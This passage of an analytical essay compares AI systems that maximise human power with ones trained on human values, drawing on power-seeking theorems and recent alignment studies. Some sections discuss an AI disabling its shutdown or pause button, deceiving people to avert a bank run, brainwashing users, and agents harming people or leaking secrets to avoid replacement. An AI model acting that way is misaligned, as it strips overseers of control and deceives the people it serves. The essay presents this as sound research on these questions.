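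### Experiments with language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a second language model to estimate how predictable each program was, and trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

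Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If each new word or symbol has a probability of 0.9, the assistant writes eleven of them, because 0.9¹¹ is 0.31 and 0.9¹² is 0.28. If the fourth has a probability of only 0.2, the assistant stops after three and lets the programmer choose.

In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. They also deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests on difficult problems, with another language model in place of the human programmer, the success rate was on average nearly three times as high as with an assistant with ordinary supervised training.

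Programmers clearly liked an assistant that stopped at the right point. It's less clear that they liked having more power, because shorter and safer suggestions are also less annoying. Predictability is also only a rough guide to which decisions matter, since a programmer may care a lot about a line that most people would write the same way.

To use Heitzig and Potham's measure outside a small grid, an AI needs a formal model of each situation that lists the people involved, what they can do and what might happen as a result. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write formal models from plain English descriptions. Of the 135 formal models produced for nine simple games, 134 passed the tests for internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the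 researchers' own versions. The average structural match was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of the mismatches were probably reasonable alternatives, because one game can have several good descriptions. Others were errors. For example, Claude Opus 5 invented new bids in a bidding game whose instructions ruled this out, and produced a model with 101 states. Djaffal and colleagues didn't calculate anyone's power from these models, but an AI that did so using the bidding-game model could credit the bidders with choices they don't have.

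## Does the case for power assume that values are separable?

Increasing people's power is a good aim for an AI only if more power lets people do better by their own values. Cannell's argument that it does, for almost any long-term values, takes those values to be a discounted sum of rewards:

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, R(sₜ) is how good that state is, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The formula is additive across times, but it doesn't have to be additive across places, because R can depend on the whole world at once. For example, R can give a human population more value when it is the last one anywhere. But R can't account for promises, desert or originals unless the state includes a record of the past.

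*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a related model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which value is a sum over regions as well as times. An agent with such values doesn't mind taking resources from regions it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use them better elsewhere.

### Most goals favour having options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the same reasoning applies to people.

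"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient. If it is stuck in one state, it gets 1/2 on average. If it can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, it gets 2/3, and with three states it gets 3/4.

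Turner and colleagues show what "most" reward functions favour by reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, or carry on and settle in one of two rooms, and the three rewards are 9, 5 and 2. Two of the six possible assignments give the 9 to shutdown and the other four give it to a room, so most assignments favour carrying on.

More power isn't always better, even with values like these. Suppose a short road leads to two towns, and a longer road leads to the same two towns and a third. The longer road gives travellers more power (3/4 rather than 2/3), but only those who prefer the third town, one in three travellers, should take it. Turner and colleagues give an example with these numbers.

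### Four pixels

Turner later dropped the assumption that value is a sum over states. We can see what this changes with an agent that controls a four-pixel picture. At each of five steps, it can flip one pixel or leave the picture alone. But if it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards changes the picture. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it has four more steps with five choices each.

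Suppose we assign values to the possible outcomes at random. How often is it better to flip pixel 2 than pixel 1?

| What the values depend on | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Pixel 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state, which then lasts for ever | 1 | 16 | 94% of the time |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 625 | 99.8% |
| The whole sequence of pictures and actions | 625 | 625 | 50% |

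The top row covers a patient agent whose values are a sum of rewards over states, since the state that lasts forever dominates the sum. The middle row allows values to be holistic in any way, so a picture might be good only if a certain other picture came before it. Yet staying alive is useful to even more of these agents, because there are many more sequences of pictures than final states. For a picture of 10,000 pixels and fifty steps, with one pixel flipped at each step, there are 10¹⁹⁶ sequences after the agent survives the first step.

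So the case for power doesn't depend on additivity. The case fails in the bottom row because a dead agent can still press its useless buttons in 625 different sequences, and these values treat each sequence as a different outcome. An agent with random values of this kind would seem to act aimlessly.

People care about how they get things as well as what they get. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. If an AI stole a fortune for its users, a measure of power based only on their bank balance would be as high as if they had earned the money, but many of them would still think stealing it was worse.

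### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general result that doesn't involve rewards or times. The agent can value final outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected value and isn't indifferent between all of them. If we know nothing else about its values, and one option offers every prospect that another does plus some more, the agent is more likely to choose the option with more. It is practically certain to choose that option if the extra prospects let it improve on the other one whatever it prefers. Free information is useful for this reason, since anyone who has it can still act as if they didn't.

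Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so comparing how much power each option gives you may not show which is better. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets you rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other three. The other lets you raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each option for two kinds of people.

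| | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Tarsney uses a pair of options like this to prove that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown values are more likely to choose. Any single number for power has to favour some kinds of values over others.

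The results of Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depend on its list of goals. If each goal is to bring about one particular outcome, ruling out an outcome gives a person −1.2 bits of power and favouring one gives 0 bits, so their AI would offer the chance to favour one. If each goal is to avoid one particular outcome, ruling one out gives 2 bits and favouring one gives 1.5 bits, so the AI would offer the chance to rule one out. The measure therefore isn't neutral between being easy and hard to please, even though it is defined without any claim about what people want.

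Tarsney's result is more informative about an agent that could come close to absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is best whatever the agent wants. Few of the choices an AI would make for ordinary people would bring it near that much power.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions and so might dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's values, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so power may still be useful on balance. But we know quite a lot about people's values, including that more people object to theft than enjoy it for its own sake.

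### Can we learn anything by counting?

Thorstad's main targets are arguments that AI agents will seize power, but two of the objections also apply to counting options on people's behalf.

One is that the count depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 starts a screensaver instead of freezing the picture, and the agent can settle on any of its 1,000 pictures of sheep. If values depend on the final state, 98 per cent of assignments now favour flipping pixel 1. This resembles Thorstad's Dreamland, where agents can move between many harmless states but never leave. A sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, but if we reply that way, we are judging which differences matter, as with the brands of toothpaste, and no longer just counting.

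Thorstad's other objection is that reassigning an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Suppose I value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap these numbers, but it doesn't follow that I could easily have had the opposite values. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible assignments favour a crime, but I'm no more tempted to commit one. Similarly, an option that is better on most reassignments of our values might be worse on the values we have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

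We count options because we don't know what people want, so counting them is less reasonable the more we know. An AI that has read much of what people have written has a lot of evidence about what they want. It would be odd for it to give a goal that nobody has ever had the same weight as one that billions of people share.

Turner now thinks it is a misconception to treat the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal. Rewards strengthen some of a system's tendencies, and the resulting system may not aim at reward at all. This makes the theorems a poor guide to what trained systems will do. This doubt matters less for the argument about human power, which only needs the options to be useful to people. But rewarding an AI for increasing human power may not give it that goal.

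### How much of the past should count?

To calculate how much power a person has, an AI needs a description of the states that person could bring about, and someone has to decide how much of the past to include in that description.

If the description covers only the present, the measure of power doesn't depend on past promises or on whether an object is the original. A museum that saves an exact copy of Lincoln's pen from a fire is in the same state as one that saves the original, so it has the same power. In the orchard example, if a vegetable field would give the neighbours slightly more options, the AI will recommend digging up the trees, even if the neighbours promised the old man they would keep them.

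Each day, a free woman can go to any of four towns, while a prisoner can only tap on one of the four walls of his cell. If only their location after ten days counts, she can reach four outcomes and he can reach one, so she has 2 bits of power and he has none. But if everything they did counts, each of them can produce 4¹⁰ histories, or about a million. If every history is a separate goal, they both have 20 bits of power, and an AI has no reason to let him out.

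This happens only if the prisoner's taps count as part of his history. If we record only which town each person was in, she still has about a million histories and he has one. But a complete record of the world would include the taps.

A complete record also undermines the simplest comparison in Tarsney's framework, in which one option offers every outcome another does and more. If outcomes are whole histories, no two options can share an outcome, because their histories differ in which option the person chose.

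This is the same redescription problem that made additivity impossible to test. When every description includes the whole past, measured power is the same for a free person and a prisoner.

### Recording some of the past

Heitzig and Potham take a middle course by including the AI's commitments in the description of each state. Two otherwise identical states count as different if the AI has made different commitments, because commitments limit what it can do later.

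In their example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two unlabelled buttons. Since people in their model expect the worst that the robot hasn't ruled out, the person has no reason to prefer either button and presses one at random. With ζ = 2, as before, the person has 0 bits of power if the robot simply does A. If it secretly plans to do A for one button and B for the other, the person has −1 bit, because they get what they want only half the time. If it commits in advance to what each button will do, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. The robot should therefore label the buttons and stick to the labels.

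Heitzig and Potham prove that it is best for the robot to commit to its plan at the start, assuming, among other things, that it is dealing with one fully rational person who doesn't care about commitments for their own sake. The record therefore includes what a promise lets people do next, but not whether breaking it is bad in itself. This is enough for a promise about buttons, but it gives no reason to keep the neighbours' promise about the old man's orchard, because he is dead and nobody has fewer options if they break it.

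We could record more facts, such as who signed with which pen, who committed which crime, and what people promised the dead. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so thirty of them could multiply it by a billion. Recording a fact has no effect unless some goals on the list refer to it, and even then the AI has to know how much those goals count.

The middle course therefore requires some knowledge of people's values, which measuring power was supposed to make unnecessary, and the result is no longer purely a measure of power. I think this is acceptable for a short list of things that nearly everyone recognises, such as promises, crimes and the origins of treasured objects, because it is much easier to say that promises to the dead might matter than to say exactly how much.

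### Selling the violin

An AI that values power has some reason to avoid irreversible losses. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for most goals, it would be better not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. But such an AI would value the vase only for the options it provides, and selling it might provide more.

Suppose a family owns a violin that belonged to their grandmother. A dealer offers a high price, but the offer expires tonight and nobody can reach the family, so their AI has to decide. (If the offer stayed open, the AI would let them decide, since having the choice gives them more power than either keeping or selling the violin.) Without the sale, the family can afford any one of four projects, such as a new roof, and can either keep the violin or give it away, which makes eight possible futures. With the dealer's money, they could afford any one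 of sixteen projects.

The best of the four projects is worth 10 to the family, the best of the sixteen is worth 12, and keeping the violin is worth 5, but the AI doesn't know this.

| | Possible futures | Power | Best future by the family's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the violin | 8 | 3 bits | 15 |
| Sell it for good | 16 | 4 bits | 12 |
| Sell it to a dealer who will sell it back at the same price | 20 | 4.3 bits | 15 |

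The AI sells the violin in either case. If the dealer will sell it back, the sale does no harm, because the family can undo it. Under Turner and colleagues' measure of power, reversible changes are also minor. If the agent can move between two states in a single step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, the power of the two states differs by at most 0.01.

If the sale is final, the AI has given the family an extra bit of power and made them worse off. To avoid this, it would have to count each future with the violin as more than three times as important as one without it. It can't work out that weighting from the number of options, because it would have to know what the violin means to the family.

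Even a dealer who will sell the violin back may not be enough. Suppose 4 of the violin's 5 points come from its never having left the family. Buying it back would leave them with the same violin and the same money as before, but it would still have been sold, so they would get only 11 points. They do best to keep the money and settle for 12.

### Which losses can people make good later?

We can sort the concerns from earlier sections the same way, by asking whether people who later had plenty of power could make up for the loss.

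| Loss | Could people with power make it good later? |
|---|---|
| A useful plant or material that runs out | Yes, if they can find or make a substitute |
| Too many copies of one kind of life | Yes, while there are resources for other kinds |
| Years of struggle with nothing to show for them | Often, if the effort can still succeed |
| A broken promise to someone still alive | Often, by making amends |
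| Undeserved suffering or an unpunished crime | Partly, while the people concerned are alive |
| A broken promise to the dead | No, since nobody can release them from it or compensate them |
| An original painting, or a friend replaced by a duplicate | No, even if the replacement is perfect |
| Human extinction | No, because nobody would be left to use the power |

History-dependent values count both for and against the case for power. They sometimes make later power more useful, because people can use it to finish what someone else began. For example, later generations can repeal an unjust law that a campaigner died fighting. If the value of each decade were fixed once it ended, the repeal could not add value to the decades already spent on the fight.

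Even on an additive view, a miserable century remains exactly as bad as it was. But an equal gain anywhere else fully offsets the loss, so people with enough resources can always try to make up the total. Someone who thinks the violin is irreplaceable might also, like Cohen, accept a large enough gain in exchange. But they need to know how large a gain is enough, and an AI that counts only their options can't tell them.

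## Is an AI that aims at human power safer than one given human values directly?

Suppose a "power AI" tries to increase people's power, while a "values AI" pursues people's values as it has learned them. A power AI that only counts options can't tell what a violin is worth to the family that owns it, whereas a values AI could, though it might have learned the family's values wrongly.

An AI that aims at human power needs answers to fewer of the questions people disagree about than one given human values directly. Two sisters who disagree about religion, children and art can both use money, health and free time. Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change, and that their behaviour doesn't settle what those goals are. Someone who walks past a bakery every morning may be dieting, saving money or late for work. An AI that aims at human power doesn't have to guess which, and people who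 keep their power can correct its mistakes later. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham cautiously concluded that moderately pursuing human power might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly.

### The same four errors

Either AI can have a wrong model of the world. The values AI has to predict what its plan will lead to. The power AI also has to predict what people could do afterwards, for each of the many goals they might have, so it has more to get wrong. Suppose it thinks Ann is certain to reach whichever of eight goals she pursues, when she would really succeed half the time. With ζ = 2, it calculates her power as 3 bits when it is really 1. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the AI's model is convenient but inaccurate, particularly about how people behave.

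A values AI can be just as prone to wishful thinking, but people will often notice when its plan makes them unhappy, whereas they may not notice that they have lost an option, such as a fire exit that is now locked, until they need it. Separable values would increase the values AI's advantage, because people could judge how well a plan went in one region without knowing about the rest. To judge how much power the plan gave them, they would still have to test options they had never used.

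Either AI's goals might also leave out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that a values AI that maximises an incomplete list can sacrifice whatever is missing. The power AI's list may leave out the same thing, but money, health and freedom usually help people get things that nobody thought to list.

Suppose people have 100 units to divide among five goods, and each good is worth the square root of the units spent on it. An even split is worth 22.4. An AI given human values directly, but which knows about only four of the goods, achieves 20. An AI that aims at human power, and uses up 10 units keeping options open before letting people divide the rest, achieves 21.2. Its advantage would be larger if human values were separable, because later power could then make up for any loss, even the loss of an original painting.

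Too much optimisation is dangerous whether an AI aims at human power or human values. One critic of Cannell's proposal imagines an AI that forces someone to sit at a machine that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no idea how to use it. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem, because the person couldn't reach any particular goal on purpose, but it may have other flaws that a powerful AI would find.

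If Ann is the only person, Heitzig and Potham's power AI favours an action that doubles her options just as strongly however many she already has. Going from two options to four raises the −1/X score by 0.25, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 0.0005. But the AI chooses between actions by the ratio of their scores, and both changes halve the score's distance from zero, so it doesn't ease off once Ann has plenty of options.

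Neither AI clearly does better under heavy optimisation, but if human values are additive, the AI that aims at human power would have a small advantage. This is because an AI given human values directly would repeat its mistake in every region, while people with power might choose different arrangements in different regions.

The main strength of an AI that aims at human power is that it can cope with changes in what people want. If 2 per cent of what people care about changed each year, an AI given human values directly and never updated would be wrong about half of what people care about after about 34 years. An AI that kept learning people's values would do better, although it might also make its task easier by changing what people want.

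The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's view that values far from a desire for power are too changeable to build into an AI. He replied that these values determine whether the distant future is worth having. People may be happy for their values to develop, but they don't want to lose them altogether.

Values that are separable across time would also help an AI that aims at human power, because it could ignore what earlier generations wanted without losing anything of value. But if the promise about the orchard still matters after everyone involved has died, an AI that was given human values directly and remembers the promise has an advantage.

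### Power that nobody gets to use

Some of the power AI's failures would occur even if values were fully separable. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5 per cent a year. They can always afford more next year than this year, so an AI that maximises next year's options will advise them to save every year until they die. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of each year, following this advice wastes much of it.

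Cannell agrees that aiming at power favours saving over spending, and says that power is a good guide only to the long-term part of what people want. Cannell adds that many purchases convert one kind of power into another. For example, someone who spends money on an evening with friends may gain social influence, though an expensive meal alone at home brings only pleasure.

When a critic mentioned the lunar lander that hovered instead of landing, Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that a lander with limited fuel and years of work to do on the ground would keep more options by landing. His reply depends on there being a later stage in which having landed is useful, and someone near the end of life may have no such stage.

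Pain matters to an AI that aims at human power only if it limits what people can do. Suppose a drug would relieve a patient's pain for a day but make them too drowsy to do anything. The AI might count freedom from pain as one of the patient's possible goals and so leave the drug within reach. But a patient with advanced dementia may be unable to choose it. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* notes that someone about to die has almost no empowerment, so a dying patient also has little power left for the AI to protect. Giving either patient the drug would make their day much better without increasing their power.

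People also give up options on purpose, for example by taking religious vows, going on long submarine trips or tying themselves to trees in protest. An AI that maximised their options at every moment would try to stop them. Heitzig and Potham's AI would interfere less, because it counts a goal as within reach only if it would eventually let the person reach it. It still has a reason to delay any permanent choice, since people keep more options while they wait.

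In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one commenter asked what the AI would do if someone wanted to die after living for 500 years. Cannell answered that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, because suffering causes suicidal thoughts and most people would rather end the suffering than their lives. But someone taking religious vows may not be suffering, so his answer doesn't justify stopping them, and an AI that aims at human power would still try to.

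Byrnes also worries that a power AI would change what people want. Suppose it could either spend Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday, or spend Monday brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. The person gains power either way, but the first option seems good and the second seems bad. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than people could gain more by creating the wealth itself.

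This is a good reply about earning money, but not about giving it away. Suppose the AI earns Ann 100 a year and she gives away 60. If it persuades her to keep everything, she has 100 instead of 40, which is two and a half times as much. The ratio is the same if the AI earns ten times more. Heitzig and Potham's measure removes much of the incentive to persuade her, because it covers every goal on the list, so changing Ann's actual goal doesn't directly increase her measured power.

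### False beliefs and pause buttons

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several other side effects. Their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make everyone less able to reach their goals. For example, it might prevent a bank run by telling each customer that nobody else is withdrawing money. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for gaps between what people expect of one another and what it expects of them. The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

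An AI that aims at human power may also stop people from switching it off. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help permanently. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to use the button too often or thinks they would lose too much power while it was paused.

Suppose the pause button gives Ann one extra bit of power, and we score each moment by −1/X. If the AI's help gives her 3 bits, it leaves the button working only if it expects to be paused less than a seventh of the time. If its help gives her 10 bits, the limit is about a thousandth. The more useful the AI thinks it is, the less willing it is to let people pause it. An AI with a wishful model of the world will overestimate its usefulness, so it could disable the button when people most need it.

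Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when they increase human power by its measure. That is little reassurance if the measure or the AI's model of the world is wrong. But a values AI that maximised outcomes would have a similar problem, because it couldn't bring about those outcomes while switched off.

### What language models learn about values

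AI developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, guided by documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They do this without writing down a complete formula for human values. Because the training text covers promises, heirlooms and grief, the models can take account of things that a count of options leaves out.

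Carlsmith points out that such models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. But a model that understands honesty may still not be honest.

It can also draw the wrong lesson from people's choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) emphasises that someone may prefer one answer to another for any of several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Tastes also differ from person to person. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well 24 reward models, which score answers during training, could match responses to different users' preferences. The best model was 49 per cent accurate, with four responses to each prompt.

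*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models infer the value behind a choice or a superficial feature of it. In one kind of test, a user always prefers formally worded options that avoid harm to informally worded options that promote justice. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoids harm or a formally worded one that promotes justice.

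Nine models followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the average to only 33 per cent.

The examples fitted a taste for formal language equally well, so these scores don't mean that the models were wrong 70 per cent of the time. In a separate check, models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they learned the user's preferences from examples in a prompt, without further training.

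Explaining the reasons during training seems to help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences as a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The copy given the affordability explanation went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

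Li and colleagues then tested larger models as company email agents that could harm people or leak secrets to avoid replacement. Training on documents that explained a set of principles, and then on examples, reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. The principles specifically addressed self-preservation, so the tests don't show how well the method works for values that the documents barely mention.

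OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much weaker effects with a different kind of document. The researchers trained one model on fictional scenarios about well-behaved AIs and another on scenarios about badly behaved ones. The models differed on questions similar to the scenarios, but after they had learned to reason, they showed little consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks. Unlike Li and colleagues, the researchers didn't follow the documents with training on good behaviour, and explanations may need that training to have a lasting effect.

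It is also hard to change one value without affecting others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how the training changed the models' behaviour on all 66. The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the models' internal activity when they applied the two values predicted this better (0.45).

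Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. So a developer who corrects one value may damage another, and rereading the constitution won't reveal the damage. Across 64 models, each trained on six values, those whose values produced more similar internal activity were better at sticking to them after the researchers inserted a response that violated them.

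None of this necessarily favours the AI that aims at human power. If developers train a language model to care about human power, it too may learn the wrong lesson from their examples, and perhaps offer people long menus of useless choices. Calculating power from a formula would avoid this problem, but it requires an accurate model of the world.

### Safe behaviour without human values

Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe without having human-like values. He accepts the value fragility thesis for the sake of argument, but thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely rather than AIs that share human values, because this leaves more room for error. Such an AI must not deceive people, resist shutdown or take over, but its reasons for refusing can be strange. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for everyday use even if it makes mistakes that no person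 would.

These refusals, like the duty to keep a promise, concern what the AI itself does, so they don't depend on whether values are separable. People would also get much of what the power AI offers, because this AI would help them pursue goals they choose themselves.

Carlsmith recognises that this could fail. An AI with an ambitious task may find a harmful way to complete it that its rules don't cover, and strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives. He hopes that less capable AIs can follow instructions well enough to help researchers make later ones safe.

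### Combining values and power

Cannell suggests using learned values for the near term and power for the long term. Each year, an AI could maximise

this year's value + λ × bits of power at the end of the year

where λ is how much a bit is worth. This avoids endless saving and gives the AI a reason to relieve pain today. It works best if values are separable across time, because it judges this year without looking at earlier ones.

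Someone still has to choose λ, the value of one bit of power. Suppose Ann has 100 units of money, spending s units is worth √s, and her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of what she keeps. She should spend about 75 units if λ is 1, 26 if it is 5, and 10 if it is 10. A student and a dying patient will want to spend very different amounts, so the AI has to learn something about their values to choose λ well.

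Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI can unlearn people's likely goals as well as learn them. It behaves more like a values AI if it learns quickly and forgets slowly, and more like a power AI if it does the reverse. Forgetting helps it adapt when people change their minds, but it might also forget a promise that people still care about.

An AI could protect promises and irreplaceable things with a list of what it must not destroy or give away without permission. It would then keep the family's violin until it could reach them. If the violin is worth 5 to the family, selling it for good would leave them 3 points worse off. If it were worth only 1, refusing to sell would leave them 1 point worse off, with 11 instead of 12. Losses like these favour a long list when the AI is unsure. Requiring permission is also better than banning sales, since the family might need the money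 for an operation.

If values are fully separable, a list of protected things is mostly unnecessary, but it causes only some delays and missed opportunities. If they aren't, the list protects some of what an AI that aims at human power would otherwise ignore. The list can't cover everything, so an AI determined to increase the family's options might keep the violin because it is listed but sell the bow because it isn't.

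### When is each approach safer?

An AI that aims at human power is safer when people will have time to use that power, will understand their options and can still correct the AI. Saving money for a newborn is a good example, because she has decades to decide how to use it. If values are separable, more decisions are like this one.

An AI that has learned human values is safer than one that aims at human power when people can't use more power, as with a dying patient who needs pain relief, or when the AI can't ask anyone and might destroy something whose value depends on its past. In both cases, this is true only if the AI has learned the relevant values well and people have first tested it on small, reversible decisions. Neither approach is safe if the AI optimises without limit and can disable its own pause button.
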